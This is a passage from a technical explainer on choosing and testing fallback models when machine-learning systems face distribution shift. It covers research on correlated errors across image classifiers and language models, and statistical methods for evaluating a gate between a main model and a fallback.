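These programs faced no distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of trained models before and after a shift, using more than 3,000 models in total. In many cases, a model's accuracy before the shift predicted its accuracy afterward almost perfectly. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that a straight line explains, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100% accuracy.

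| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to images with uniform random noise | 0.44 |

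On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and other classical models followed the same line as deep networks when accuracy after the shift was plotted against in-distribution accuracy. Models stayed on this line when their size changed or when they were trained on as little as 1% of the data. A small model with lower in-distribution accuracy was therefore also less accurate after the shift, despite being simpler.

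A simplified calculation shows how such a line can arise. Miller and colleagues consider two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α, multiplies their spread by γ and moves the centres in a random direction. With many input variables, a random direction has almost no overlap with the direction that any given linear classifier uses, so it affects all of them about equally little. If Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

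**Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before).**

With α/γ = 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 88% and one with 80% falls to 72%, so the first model remains more accurate. A model trained on different data can deviate from this pattern if those data contain information about the direction of the shift.

The exceptions matter when choosing a fallback. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from above.

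A linear relationship between models' accuracies does not prove that the models make the same errors. A and B, for example, would occupy the same point on such a graph. A 2019 study of image classifiers by Mania and colleagues provides more direct evidence. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) reports that the study found that accurate models rarely make mistakes that less accurate ones avoid. A weaker fallback of this kind would therefore correct few of the main model's errors.

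### Language models with the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 language models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

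On the larger leaderboard, the match rate was about 7 points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 8 points higher for pairs with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. Using a fallback from another company may therefore help less than expected.

The random baseline is probably too low, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If two independent models each choose among three wrong answers with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, they match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. The measure also omits how often both models are wrong, which determines how many errors a fallback could correct. Identical wrong answers do additional harm if the gate relies on disagreement, because the gate can't detect them.

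Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their replies to open-ended questions, since texts with common patterns take less space when compressed together. They then scored how often pairs of models failed together on other tests, where 0 is the level expected by chance, given how tempting each wrong answer is, and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most different patterns scored 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared failure. The overall relation between pattern differences and shared failure is modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning.

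Shared errors also occur in numerical answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64–0.67 between 15 models' errors on estimation questions, after limiting the influence of extreme values. Unlike Kim and colleagues, it found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies in forecasting 568 events. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who always answer 50% make identical errors.

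A gate may also fail to flag the shared errors. In an exploratory test on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no gate can correct inputs on which every available model is wrong. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so a perfect gate would reach 94.8% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. That difference is the most a gate could gain. On an easier set of questions, a perfect gate would have gained 4.4 points, but the best of four learned gates achieved only about 9% of that gain, and even this could have been chance.

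For two models, the error rates and the correlation between errors determine how often both are wrong. For a chain with several fallbacks, error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often every model is wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them fail independently. The three never fail together if the third is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other right, but they fail together on a quarter of inputs if the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. A developer therefore has to count how often the whole chain fails.

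### Choosing a fallback with different faults

These findings suggest that a fallback that uses the same data and inputs as the main model may share its faults, even if it has less capacity. There is more reason to expect different errors from a fallback that uses different data, different inputs or a physical law.

The most direct evidence comes from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who compared a standard ImageNet classifier with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one model of each pair classified correctly. This number was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting point, higher when they differed in architecture or training objective, and highest when they had different training data. Averaging the predictions of the standard model (76.5% accuracy) and its most differently trained partner (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy.

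Their results also suggest that a gate could use the difference. CLIP did better on human-made objects and the standard model on nature, and each tended to be more confident on images that only it classified correctly. Even a version of CLIP with 63.3% accuracy raised the standard model's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. But these tests used ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show that the errors stay different after a shift.

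In the travel-time predictor, shared inputs can make the main model and the fallback fail together. If a map lists a closed bridge as open, a neural network, a linear model and the speed-limit formula may all use the same impossible route. A linear model trained on the same trips as the neural network also lacks examples of unfamiliar roads. The formula doesn't need those examples, but it ignores congestion. The range of past trip times on the detour would avoid the map error, if somebody had recorded such trips.

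Other evidence limits the hypothesis. In Kumar and colleagues' tests under distribution shift, pairing a standard classifier with a robust one was only 0.3 points better than pairing two robust ones. In Amazon's query predictor, the local and global models were trained on different data but had almost the same average error on flagged queries that ran longer than five minutes. In the gene experiments, linear models sometimes did better than deep ones in new conditions, so a simple fallback may still be useful even if it was trained on the same data as the main model.

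When the fallback is a physical model, separate error rates are not enough to determine how often it and the main model fail on the same cases. In the weather comparison, the physical model missed 47 of every 100 heat records and the learned model, Aurora, missed 73. Both therefore missed between 20 and 47 of the same records, so the physical model forecast between 26 and 53 of the 73 that Aurora missed. We would need a count of the records both models missed to know how much the physical model could help.

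### Testing both models together

Lin and colleagues recommend testing on a whole hospital, region or period withheld from training, instead of a random sample. A test can also withhold a range of values, as the engineering benchmark did. Miller and colleagues held out entire cameras in their wildlife data, and in their satellite data they used images from 2002–2013 for training and images from 2016–2018 for testing. The held-out data must also be absent from the fallback's training, or a broadly trained fallback may seem to generalize when it has already learned from the test site.

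The developer then runs both models on every held-out input and records whether each model is right. The next table shows an invented test on 2,000 trips from a new district, with a different gate threshold in each row.

| Flagged trips | Main model's errors on them | Fallback's errors on them | Total errors with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always main model) | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 40 | 16 | 10 | 294 |
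| 200 | 70 | 46 | 276 |
| 600 | 150 | 140 | 290 |
| 2,000 (always fallback) | 300 | 440 | 440 |

Over the whole district, the fallback is much worse than the main model. On the 600 flagged trips, it makes fewer errors in total than the main model does. But on the last 400 trips added, it makes 94 errors and the main model makes 80, so the gate should flag fewer trips.

The developer should choose the threshold on one set of held-out sites and measure the gain on another. Otherwise, part of the measured gain may be due to chance. Chen took a similar precaution, using random subsets of questions instead of sites, and also compared the gate with random switching at the same average cost. This comparison shows whether the gate adds anything beyond using the second model more often. In systems with feedback, the developer has to rerun the entire system at each threshold because switching changes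 later inputs, as it did with the two climate gates.

### How few flagged examples there are

If a gate flags 2% of inputs and one input in ten receives a label, a developer needs 20,000 inputs to obtain 40 labelled flagged examples. Suppose, as in the table, the main model is wrong on 16 of these and the fallback on 10. Both are wrong on 6, so only the main model is wrong on b = 10 and only the fallback on c = 4. The fallback's advantage is (10 − 4)/40 = 15 percentage points. For n flagged examples, its standard error is approximately

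**√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(14 − 36/40) / 40 = 9.0 points.**

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −3 to +33 points, so the fallback could be slightly worse than the main model or much better. With 400 flagged examples in the same proportions, the interval would run from 9 to 21 points.

Observing few failures is also weak evidence of reliability. If a program passes 200 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 1.5%. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, version 22 passed its 200 acceptance tests and then failed 9,656 times in a million tests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the level of reliability that life-critical software requires.

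These intervals also assume that the examples are independent. Forty delayed trips on one closed road may amount to a single event, so the number of separate sites or incidents can matter more than the number of inputs.

### Why the next shift needs its own test

A narrow confidence interval for one district applies only to more trips from that district and doesn't account for differences between districts. A fallback that beats the main model in all five held-out districts could still lose in 45% of districts overall, because a fallback that wins in only 55% of districts would win all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that future districts resemble a random sample from the same population as the held-out ones.

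A small change in the shift can alter whether models fail together. When Miller and colleagues replaced uniform noise on CIFAR-10 with noise whose correlations matched those of ordinary images, the R² between accuracy before and after the shift rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions without changing their content. For almost every question, at least one model had been right with the options, but on 10 questions all the models were wrong without them.

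Developers can therefore keep testing by running the fallback silently beside the main model. The system logs both predictions for every input, but users see only the main model's. Once outcomes are known, developers can update the two-by-two counts separately for flagged and unflagged inputs. The unflagged counts show how many of the main model's errors the gate misses and how many of those the fallback would have corrected. A silent run also measures response times and reveals missing inputs before anyone relies on the fallback.

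As with the temporary language-model fallback, the developer needs to keep running both models on at least a sample of inputs after launch to tell whether switching still helps. For a robot, logged predictions are not enough because the fallback's actions would have led to different situations, so the developer needs simulations or supervised trials in which the fallback takes control.
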